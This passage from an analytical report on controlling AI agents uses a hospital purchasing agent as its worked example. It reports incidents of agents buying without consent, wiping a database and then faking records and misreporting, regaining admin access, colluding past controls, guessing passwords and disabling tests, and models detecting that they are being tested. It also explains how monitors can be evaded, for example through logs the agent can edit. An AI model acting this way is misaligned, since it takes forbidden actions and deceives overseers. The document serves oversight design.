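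A permission limits an agent only if something enforces it, which is easy to overlook when filling in the table. Stix and colleagues mention a user who asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option. Operator bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to get consent before purchases. In another case, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. A board should therefore assume that an agent may not follow a rule in its instructions, and work out the worst credible result as if the rule weren't there.

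The framework includes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. To define them, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for loss-of-control scenarios and found 40, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They then looked for an official threshold to compare these costs with. They chose one from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. They adjusted this for inflation, to about $1.4 billion, and used it as the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control. They classed eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded and four, all about human extinction, as strict. Because none fell below the threshold, they don't count deviations as loss of control.

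Stix and colleagues plot these scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But they had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both measures. Readers therefore can't use the graph to tell a short, severe disaster from a slow one that is hard to stop if both have the same estimated cost.

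The degrees may help a government decide which deployments deserve national attention, but they don't help the hospital board choose between two versions of a purchasing agent, because almost anything that could happen to its budget counts as a deviation. Severity and persistence still matter, and the board can estimate them separately, as the rate of loss and the time until someone stops it.

### Finding unsafe control actions

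A list of what an agent can access shows what it could do by itself. Harm can also come from the way the agent, the staff and the software around it interact, even when each of them works as intended. Safety engineers can look for such cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part broke. Barrett and colleagues adapt STPA to AI systems.

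STPA has four steps, and the hospital group could apply them like this.

The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient going without treatment, and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to those losses, such as having less than a week's supply of saline in stock.

The control structure is a diagram of who controls what, through which actions, and with what feedback. The purchasing agent is part of two control loops. It controls the stores by placing orders and gets feedback from the stock database. The purchasing manager controls the agent by approving its orders or suspending it, and she gets feedback from its record of orders.

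**Unsafe control actions.** For every action in the drawing, they ask how it could be unsafe in each of four ways:

| | The agent orders saline | The manager suspends the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It doesn't happen when needed | The stores run out | Bad orders continue |
| It happens when not needed | The group pays for saline it can't store | Nobody orders supplies while the agent is idle |
| It happens at the wrong time | The delivery arrives after the flu season has begun | The bad orders have already shipped |
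| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A standing order continues after the shelves are full | The agent restarts before anyone has found the fault |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts look for reasons why each of these might happen. Suppose the stock database updates at midnight, as its designers intended, and a rush of patients one afternoon uses up most of the saline. At six o'clock the agent reads figures from before the rush, which show enough saline, so it orders none. No part has failed, so inspecting the parts would find no fault. Possible remedies include updating the database hourly or letting any ward order saline without the agent.

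Organisations can easily forget the manager's column, but if they analyse only the agent's actions, they will miss that suspending the agent can also hurt patients. Barrett and colleagues expect wrong timing and wrong duration to be the hardest problems with AI, because a person may be much slower than the system they control. They also include a scenario in which a system has unintended goals and obeys an off switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with those goals.

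According to Barrett and colleagues, an earlier application of STPA to an AI system identified causes that less structured methods may miss, but no such technique is guaranteed to find every hazard. Their own detailed analysis covers a single human controller and leaves out agents that collude, so it would not have covered the most important feature of the Hugging Face incident. They do not settle whether the method could apply to systems far more intelligent than people, but they note that a chief executive already controls an organisation that knows much more than she does.

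### What a mistake could cost

The group's exposure through the ordering system is the most it could lose there, which is the rate of loss multiplied by the time it takes to notice and stop it. In an invented example, the system accepts ten orders an hour from the agent, each worth up to $20,000. Staff review the orders every six hours, day and night, and the IT department needs another hour to withdraw the agent's login.

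exposure = 10 orders × $20,000 × (6 + 1) hours = $200,000 an hour × 7 hours = $1.4 million

The board finds this too much. Most orders are worth less than $5,000, so it sets the agent's limit at that amount and sends larger orders to a person. It also has staff check every two hours and lets the purchasing manager suspend the agent herself, which takes her at most half an hour.

exposure = $50,000 an hour × 2.5 hours = $125,000

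The two changes multiply, and the board can see what each would do without the other:

| | Stopped after 7 hours | Stopped after 2.5 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 an hour | $1.4 million | $500,000 |
| $50,000 an hour | $350,000 | $125,000 |

The lower limit is the better choice. It removes three quarters of the exposure and takes some staff time on large orders, whereas checks every two hours mean paying staff all night. It also creates a safety risk, because a large emergency order now has to wait for a person.

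The board can compare the worst-case loss with the agent's savings without knowing how likely a mistake is. If the agent saves $30,000 a month, one worst-case error would wipe out about four months of savings under the tighter limits and nearly four years under the looser ones.

The calculation covers only money and assumes that each extra hour costs the same. Stix and colleagues cite evidence that longer power cuts, heatwaves and banking crises do more economic damage, but this doesn't show that the damage grows at a steady rate. A ward can manage without a saline delivery for an hour, but possibly not for a day. A false entry in the stock database might cost nothing until a patient needs an item that isn't in stock, so the board has to set limits on access to the database separately.

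### Access that is not on the list

The $125,000 figure applies only to orders placed through the ordering system. Suppose the IT department had automatically given the agent an e-mail account, as it does every new user, and nobody had listed it. A supplier writes to offer 12% off in return for a three-year contract worth $9 million, and the agent, which is supposed to save money, replies that the group accepts. The limit of $5,000 an order doesn't apply to e-mail. The manager suspends the agent within half an hour of noticing, but that doesn't cancel the contract. The group may have to honour it, or pay lawyers to establish whether it must.

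If the agent has several routes to cause a loss, with rates r₁, r₂ and so on and times to stop t₁, t₂ and so on, then

total exposure ≤ r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + … + rₙtₙ

The sum is a limit only if it includes every route. A missing route adds an unknown amount, and tightening the terms for the listed routes doesn't reduce that amount.

Unlisted access can also make the listed terms wrong. If the agent can edit its own order limit, the rate is no longer $50,000 an hour. If it can alter the records that staff check, or has found a second login, the time is no longer two and a half hours. The OpenAI agents showed that this can happen when some of them regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind. If each of six hospitals has its own agent with a $50,000 hourly limit, the group's limit is $300,000 an hour. Agents that share information, as OpenAI's did, might well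 reach it together.

The usual protection is to refuse everything that isn't on the list. If the list omits something the agent needs, the agent can't do part of its job, and someone will soon report it. It also helps to set another limit where the agent has no access, such as having the bank keep no more than $150,000 in the account the agent pays from. That would stop runaway payments by any route, but it wouldn't stop the agent from promising to pay later.

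The list also goes out of date when the model improves. A newer model may be able to get into the payroll with a login that an older one could use only to read prices. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the UK's AI Security Institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, a pace at which the length grows more than fivefold in a year. Stix and colleagues recommend a new assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. A new model should count as such a change, even if the supplier describes it as a routine upgrade.

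### How much evidence justifies more control

After some months without trouble, the board will want to loosen the limits. If the agent has a probability p of making a serious mistake on each order, the chance that it places n orders without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. So after 300 orders without a serious mistake, the board can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out a rate of, say, one in 200.

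Raising the exposure from $125,000 back to $1.4 million would make the worst mistake 11.2 times as expensive. To show that the agent is reliable enough to offset this, the board would need 11.2 times as many clean orders, or about 3,360, which would take twelve weeks at 40 orders a day.

The sum's weak point is its assumption that the next orders will resemble the last ones. Twelve weeks of summer don't include a flu season, and ordinary orders, however many, won't show what the agent does in its first shortage. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a trial. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of test runs. Real orders under tight limits are therefore better evidence than a staged test. The board could also have each wider permission expire after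 a few months unless it votes to renew it.

### Why institutions give away more than they plan to

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes two ways AI systems can gain dangerous amounts of access. People may grant it because they underestimate the risk or want a quick gain, or a system may exploit weaknesses to extend the access it has. The two can also combine. The procedure above mainly guards against granting too much access by accident, and a board that follows it carefully can still gradually allow too much.

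Competition is the most obvious pressure to loosen the limits. Another hospital group lets its agent sign three-year contracts and gets the 12% discount. The first board then has to explain to its finance committee why caution is worth losing that discount. The savings would appear in the accounts every month, but an accident that the limits prevented would not.

Convenience can also weaken a limit, in a way that is harder to notice. Every order over $5,000 goes to the purchasing manager, who approves nearly all of them. After three months she stops reading them properly, and after six she suggests raising the limit back to $20,000 to clear the queue. The request is reasonable, but granting it would raise the exposure from $125,000 to $500,000. If the board refuses, she may keep approving large orders without reading them, and her approval would then be no safeguard against mistakes.

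The loss of staff skills is the hardest to reverse. When the agent arrives, eight people know how to buy supplies for a hospital. Three years later only two are left, and neither has dealt with the saline supplier by phone. The manager can still suspend the agent in half an hour, but doing so would now stop all purchasing. If she waits another ten hours while someone assembles a temporary team, the exposure at $50,000 an hour rises to $625,000, even though nobody has changed the agent's permissions. Barrett and colleagues list this sort of dependency among the causes of loss of control. An organisation can slow its growth by having staff place some orders by hand every week, though this gives up part of the savings.

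Stix and colleagues expect these pressures to bring about a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has enough capability and access that a single malfunction could cause loss of control. From there, they argue, most paths eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance. Whether that happens depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, but if safeguards improved fast enough to halve that risk every year, the total would never reach 2%. Their argument shows that a society in this state has to keep improving its safeguards, but it doesn't show that the effort must fail.

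### Whether institutions can hold on to control

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the worry from single organisations to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without people. Companies need workers and customers who earn wages, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do this work more cheaply, institutions lose one of their main reasons to consider what people want.

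People could still vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect their votes and purchases to have less influence. Customers who earn less have less effect on what companies make. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states do today. Each change makes the next one easier, because companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on influencing law and culture. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone, even if every hospital's agent did exactly what its board asked.

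Narayanan and Kapoor reach a much calmer conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the same year. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think institutions can keep capable systems from gaining power. They argue that a technology's effects depend on how fast organisations, laws and habits adapt to it, which usually takes decades, and that a system has to perform reliably in less important decisions long before anyone trusts it with consequential ones. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI, and they recommend familiar controls such as audits, fail-safes and least privilege.

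Both sides agree that a capable system has only as much power as its surroundings allow, but they disagree about whether institutions will keep having a reason to restrict it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation, liability and the commercial cost of failure to provide that reason. That seems right where failures are quick and visible and the company responsible pays for them, as when a driverless car hits someone. It is less convincing for the saline reserve, where the savings come every month, the shortage comes once in several years and the patients bear much of the harm. Even a strong financial motive isn't always enough. Knight Capital had one for connecting its $2 million limit to something that could stop an order, but it hadn't done so.

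In its early stages, the process Kulveit and colleagues describe looks just like successful automation, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against them. They also have to assume that people will fail to use their votes and property rights while these still work. Lost skills and dependence make such a failure more plausible but not inevitable, and governments have often restricted profitable technologies after the public turned against them.

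### AI companies as a test case

AI companies give their own systems more work than almost anyone else does, and some of the most recent evidence on how quickly this happens comes from the British government. On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the directors of the AI Security Institute, described the trend in a four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Faisal gives the letter's figures for Anthropic, and ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, gives those for OpenAI:

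| Measure | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI leads | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| Agents' work that an OpenAI researcher directs in a working day | Half of an eight-hour day | Nearly six eight-hour days |

If agents do six eight-hour days of work, a researcher who spends one eight-hour day checking it has ten minutes for each hour of their work. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI's agents complete almost half of their research tasks that take several hours without human help. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform, where an automated monitor had flagged some 100,000 records and people had read about 50 of them. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its September use of research agents at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Slowing agents down to a speed that people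 can follow would therefore be expensive for a company.

The directors concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is no reliable evidence the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

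These figures are evidence against the expectation that institutions will hand over consequential work only slowly. The rise from under 1% to 26% took six months, in a field that Stix and colleagues classify as high-stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that AI research is a special case, because the company that builds the system also uses it, understands it better than any hospital would, and needs no outside approval. According to ai-monitor, companies use their most capable models internally for months before any public authority sees them, so the regulators and customers who might slow a hospital's adoption of AI have little influence at this stage.

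The letter is weaker evidence for disempowerment. A system can lead a piece of research without controlling what the company does next. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on the use of AI to build AI notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The published figures measure how much work the companies have delegated. To judge whether the companies could take that work back, a regulator would also need to know how long it would take to stop the agents and how much of the research staff could still do by themselves.

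## Designing systems that reach their goals with less control

The hospital board's limits restrict what the purchasing agent can reach, regardless of what it would do with more access. Developers can also change how an agent chooses its actions, so that it finishes its task without taking or destroying more than the task requires. They could penalise side effects, make the system optimise less hard, or build a system that only makes predictions. Each of these approaches makes a system less useful in some way, and researchers have studied them much less in current language-model agents than in theory or in simple games.

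### Penalties for side effects

People can correct a flawed goal once they notice the flaw, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already broken something the corrected goal needs. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty to prevent this, called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent its main reward function and a set of auxiliary ones, which stand for other goals it might have had. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after that action with how well it could do so after doing nothing:

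penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the main reward and λ sets how strict the penalty is. The scale is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, which keeps the choice of units from mattering.

Suppose the purchasing agent has three auxiliary goals: filling the stores before a flu season, replacing a supplier at short notice, and changing staff pay. If the scale and λ are both 10 (invented numbers), the agent subtracts the whole penalty.

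| Action | Main reward | Filling the stores | Replacing a supplier | Changing pay | Penalty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate a lower price for saline | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cancel the second supplier's contract | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | −2 |
| Use a spare login to the payroll | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 8 | −2 |

The penalty leads the agent to negotiate instead of using the payroll login. Cancelling the contract destroys options and the login adds them, but the formula penalises both because it measures only the size of the change. If it counted only losses, the login would incur no penalty and the agent would use it. Turner and colleagues count gains mainly to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. When doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off switch greatly increases what the agent can still do, so it incurs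 a large penalty.

The designers don't have to list everything they value. Having to do so was the weak point of the remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in a simple test. They think this works because goals overlap. For example, spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor.

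The main objection is that the result depends on the baseline, the situation with which the agent compares its actions. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, a purchasing agent could lower its penalty by keeping saline from the wards, because stocks fall as wards treat patients. Another possible baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In one test with this baseline, an agent earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing acting now with doing nothing now at each step.

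That comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent can disable its off switch at either of two steps. Disabling it at the first step seems to change little, because the agent could still disable it at the second. With the discount rate Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is 1 instead of 250. They fix this by having the agent look several steps ahead, which requires a good model of its surroundings.

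Their reply still assumes that doing nothing is safe. If the purchasing agent does nothing, the wards run out of saline, so every routine order counts as a large effect. The board could use a human buyer's standing order as the baseline instead, but then the agent would be only as safe as that order.

In five small grid worlds, the version that looked ahead finished its task without the side effect wherever that was possible, and it let itself be shut down in the world that tested shutdown. The versions that didn't look ahead, or that counted only losses, disabled the off switch. But when λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and left the agent unable to do anything else.

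Nobody can calculate how well an agent could pursue thirty other goals in a real hospital. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces those calculations with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models. The method adjusts its strictness after each violation, which kept violations close to a chosen rate in coding tasks and text-based games. It requires feedback soon after each action on whether the action did harm, but cancelling a saline contract may not cause harm until winter.

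### Choosing at random among good plans

An agent that always picks the plan with the highest score will pick a harmful plan if that one scores highest. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It works like this:

1. Start from a base distribution, meaning a set of possible plans and how likely each is under ordinary behaviour, such as that of a human buyer.
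2. Rank the plans by how well they are expected to serve the goal.
3. Keep the top share q, for example the top 1%.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

Suppose a human buyer would choose a certain harmful plan once in 10,000 times. If there are 10,000 equally likely plans, the top 1% contains 100 of them. At worst the harmful plan is one of the 100, and the quantilizer picks it with a chance of 1 in 100. If it isn't among them, the chance is zero. In general,

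chance of picking a plan ≤ its chance in the base distribution / q

which here is (1/10,000) / 0.01 = 1/100. A maximiser would pick the plan every time if it had the highest score.

The same factor limits the expected cost. If a human buyer's bad plans cost the group an average of $50 per decision, the bad plans of a quantilizer that uses the top 1% cost it an average of at most $5,000 per decision. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if you can't tell whether any particular apple is good.

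The bound applies to each choice separately, so it weakens quickly over many choices. If the agent places 40 orders a day and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful, it has a 33% chance of choosing a harmful order within a day, compared with 0.4% for the human buyer. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The agent could instead choose a whole month's purchasing plan at once, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for such many-step decisions. The limit would then be 1 in 100 per month, but only if no more than one in 10,000 of the human buyer's monthly plans were harmful. A buyer who places 1,200 orders a month, with one in 10,000 harmful, makes at least one harmful order in about 11% of months. Dividing 11% by 0.01 gives a limit above 100%, which is useless. The board also has records of far fewer months than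 orders, so it would know much less about the base distribution.

*Embedded Agency* raises the harder problem of where a trusted base distribution would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling plans from a generative model and keeping the best one. If the model generates the harmful plan only once in 10,000 times, keeping the best of 100 samples gives roughly the same 1 in 100 limit on the chance of choosing that plan. If the model generates it once in 200 times, the limit rises to about 40%. By the rule for clean orders, the board would need to see about 30,000 plans, all harmless, to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

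A defender can reply that the bound is relative to the buyers' own mistakes, which the hospital group already accepts. A quantilizer based on the buyers' behaviour multiplies the expected harm by at most a known factor. This assurance is useful if the buyers' worst mistakes are tolerable, but of little use if even one of them would be a disaster.

Quantilization also limits performance. A quantilizer that draws only one sample is no better than the people it copies, and improving on their plans loosens the bound. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simple control tasks and games, each with a flawed score. In Video Pinball, for instance, a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers beat the maximising agents on all three tasks, but only one quantilizer, on one task, clearly beat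 imitation of human players. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey also proved that the guarantee is useful only if there is a limit to how much the score can understate a plan's value.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that optimising less hard would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. It is more favourable towards shortening the planning horizon during training. The developer rewards each step according to its near-term results and an overseer's approval, and ignores what happens later. The purchasing agent would then get no reward in training for a series of harmless-looking orders that eventually left the group dependent on one supplier. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on language-model agents in 2025 and found that it can prevent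 cheating that takes several steps to succeed, including in a programming task. However, the agent also gets no reward for a good long-term plan unless the overseer recognises it as one.

### Systems that predict and don't act

A system that only answers questions can't place an order or log in to an account. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes in the world over others). Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no such preferences, and it could only give probabilities and explanations.

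The proposed system generates theories that might explain its data, then averages their predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simpler and better supported by the data. Suppose two theories fit the hospital group's records equally well and are equally simple. One predicts a 40% chance of a saline shortage if the group drops its second supplier, and the other predicts a 2% chance. The system should answer 21%. An ordinary neural network might settle on the second theory and confidently answer 2%.

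*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could avoid creating hidden goals. The training data would record, for example, that a supplier called its deliveries reliable, but leave open whether they are. The predictor would then learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training would also never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it would have no incentive to give answers that steer people.

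They prove that, under stated assumptions,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group possible predictors by how well each one meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the share after training would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm. They haven't measured either number, so the conclusion depends on these arguments. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as a sincere but wrong forecast of a mild flu season.

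Users could easily make a system designed without agency act like an agent. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out each answer and feed in the results. They say another copy of the system could check each question and answer and block those with too high a risk of harm, but that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

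In the later design, any agency the system needs comes from separate code that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of code that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and the system installs the patch only if they fall within limits that people set beforehand. This is an improvement for a careful hospital board, because its staff could read and change the code that contains the goal. The design wouldn't stop a user who removes the check. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the non-profit developing the system, says that the safety argument doesn't by itself cover larger agents built on the predictor, although LawZero is currently researching such extensions.

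Without the extensions, the hospital gets forecasts but somebody still has to place the orders, which gives up much of the saving. A manager who follows every forecast without thinking has handed the decision to the system anyway. There is also no working system to judge yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still under construction in November 2026, and LawZero's listed research includes an overview of the design but no performance results.

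### Stopping when a task can't be done

The agents in the Hugging Face incident went furthest beyond what they were allowed to do when they couldn't finish their tasks honestly. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents recognise such a situation and act on it. They took 102 programming repairs that an agent could complete and added obstacles, such as making the source files read-only. The agent needed outside help to get past some obstacles, but could simply try again after others.

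Across eight models, in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to show that it needed help, after about seven or eight steps on average. In most of these runs, the agent then kept going. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

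They then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions to use it for obstacles they couldn't remove:

| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used up the limit on steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average tool calls after there was enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Made an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

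Telling the agents explicitly that they could ask for help made a large difference, even though they already had the honest option of ending a run and marking the work as unverified. But it didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only 19.7% of these runs. In a separate test, automatic reminders of the evidence raised its rate of asking for help from 16.3% to 42.5%, without significantly changing how many ordinary tasks it solved.

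Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for finishing, but they changed only the tools, instructions and reminders. They left it to future work to train agents to stop, so their results don't show how well that would work. A simple calculation suggests that such training would have to discourage cheating without encouraging agents to give up on difficult tasks. If finishing a task earns a reward of 1 and stopping earns nothing, an agent with an impossible task and a 5% chance of cheating successfully can expect 0.05 from cheating, so training favours the attempt. If an honest report of failure earns 0.1, reporting is better, but the agent would then also do better to give up on a difficult task that it had an 8% chance of finishing honestly.

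Agents sometimes give up too soon. In ten of Chen and colleagues' runs, agents with the new tool asked for help with a temporary fault that would have cleared if they had kept trying. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) found 61 cases in long security tasks where agents did something they had earlier described in their notes as impossible. Developers therefore can't simply reward an agent for stopping whenever it judges a task impossible. They need tasks that they already know are possible or impossible, including some that are possible but hard.

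*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required a tool they lacked. No model was best at both completing the possible tasks and recognising the impossible ones, so a board can't assume that the most capable agent will also stop when it should. Agents that continued until the task failed processed 2.3 to 5 times as much text as those that stopped early, so stopping early would also save money.

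An agent that stops also has to report accurately what it has done. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that several models reported their progress accurately before starting a task, but partway through they often named a stage they had already passed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, nearly all the requests for help identified the obstacle, but 35.7% didn't fully explain what the agent had already done or checked. A purchasing manager who received such a request would know that the saline supplier had refused an order, but might not know that the agent had already ordered half the saline elsewhere.

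## Noticing early that a system is exceeding its limits

If an agent's own reports can be incomplete, the purchasing manager needs other ways to tell that something is wrong. She needs to find out early, because the damage depends largely on how long a problem goes unnoticed. To build a warning system, the hospital group has to decide in advance which signs to watch, how strong a sign must be to raise an alert, who receives the alert, and what that person then does.

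### From indicators to alerts

The Institute for Security and Technology borrows its method, called indications and warning, from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts worked out what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as building up equipment, and watched for it. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. For example, an agent getting access that nobody gave it is an indicator, and a log entry that shows the purchasing agent in the payroll system is an indication.

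The institute proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Several of these are partly about motives, which nobody can observe directly, so the hospital group has to define signs of them that would appear in a log or a storeroom. This is fairly easy for unauthorised resource acquisition, where the institute suggests looking for unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permission. It is much harder for scheming. The institute suggests looking for gaps in the agent's written reasoning, but a logging fault can also cause them.

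For the purchasing agent, five of the indicators might become these alerts:

| Indicator | Sign | Threshold | Who receives the alert | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Connection to a system that isn't on the access list | One | IT officer on call | Suspend the agent, then investigate |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Order placed after a suspension | One | IT officer and chief executive | Withdraw every login |
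| Deception | Gap between the stock database and a hand count | 5% on any critical item | Stores supervisor | Staff order that item by hand until they can explain the gap |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Saline stock falls while savings rise | Less than ten days' supply | Chief pharmacist | Order saline and review the agent's goal |
| Drift | Share of orders just under the $5,000 limit | Twice last quarter's share | Purchasing manager | Read 50 of those orders |

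The first two thresholds are strict because there should hardly ever be an innocent explanation for crossing them. The saline threshold is ten days because the analysts had already classed less than a week's supply as a hazard, so an alert at seven days would leave no time for a delivery.

The hand count is slow, but the agent can't edit it. The institute describes a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, then created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its users that they couldn't restore the data. The institute classes this as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming, which assumes a lot about the assistant's motives. The assistant could also have been confused, but either way, anyone who relied on its account would have been misled.

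Each alert needs one named recipient, and a second who gets it if the first doesn't answer within, say, 15 minutes. At Knight Capital, nobody had the job of acting on the warning e-mails. It also helps to decide on the response beforehand. An officer who gets an alert at night has good reasons to wait, because suspending the agent stops all purchasing and the last ten alerts were probably false. The group should also treat a missing log as an alert, because a night without alerts could mean that the monitor is broken.

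The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across deployments. The criteria for Level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case, concealment, and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of the report's authors explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

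The Hugging Face incident shows how hard these levels are to apply. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. The agents also took access without permission, faked records and coordinated to get around controls, which looks like Level 4. But OpenAI could still stop them, so by the reversibility test it was Level 3 at most. The levels may help a government describe a trend, but the hospital group would do better to base its responses on individual signs.

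### False alarms and missed alarms

When the event is rare, most alerts are false even if the monitor is good. Suppose the group's agents take 100,000 logged actions a month and 10 of them really exceed the agents' limits. A monitor catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions. It then raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alerts are real. In general,

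share of alerts that are real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of actions that exceed the limits, s is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags by mistake.

A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the real cases. With invented but plausible figures, and ten minutes to check each alert:

| Threshold | Real cases caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Staff time a month |
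| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| Medium | 7 | 100 | 6.5% | 18 hours |
| High | 4 | 10 | 29% | 2 hours |

If a missed case costs $20,000 and checking an alert costs $10, the low threshold is the cheapest. It costs about $30,000 a month in missed cases and staff time, compared with $61,000 for the medium threshold and $120,000 for the high one.

But this assumes that staff check every alert. If they have time for only 200 a month and pick them at random, they find about 2 of the 10 real cases with the low threshold, but still find 7 with the medium one. So when a monitor raises more alerts than staff can check, they miss more real cases than they would with a less sensitive monitor. Anthropic's backlog of unread flagged records is the same problem on a much larger scale.

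A second check can help a lot. Suppose the group automatically runs every alert from the low threshold through another monitor with the same error rates, and a person sees only what both flag. That leaves about 8 real cases and 10 false alarms, so nearly half of the alerts are real. This works only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently. If both read a log that the agent can edit, a false entry gets past both.

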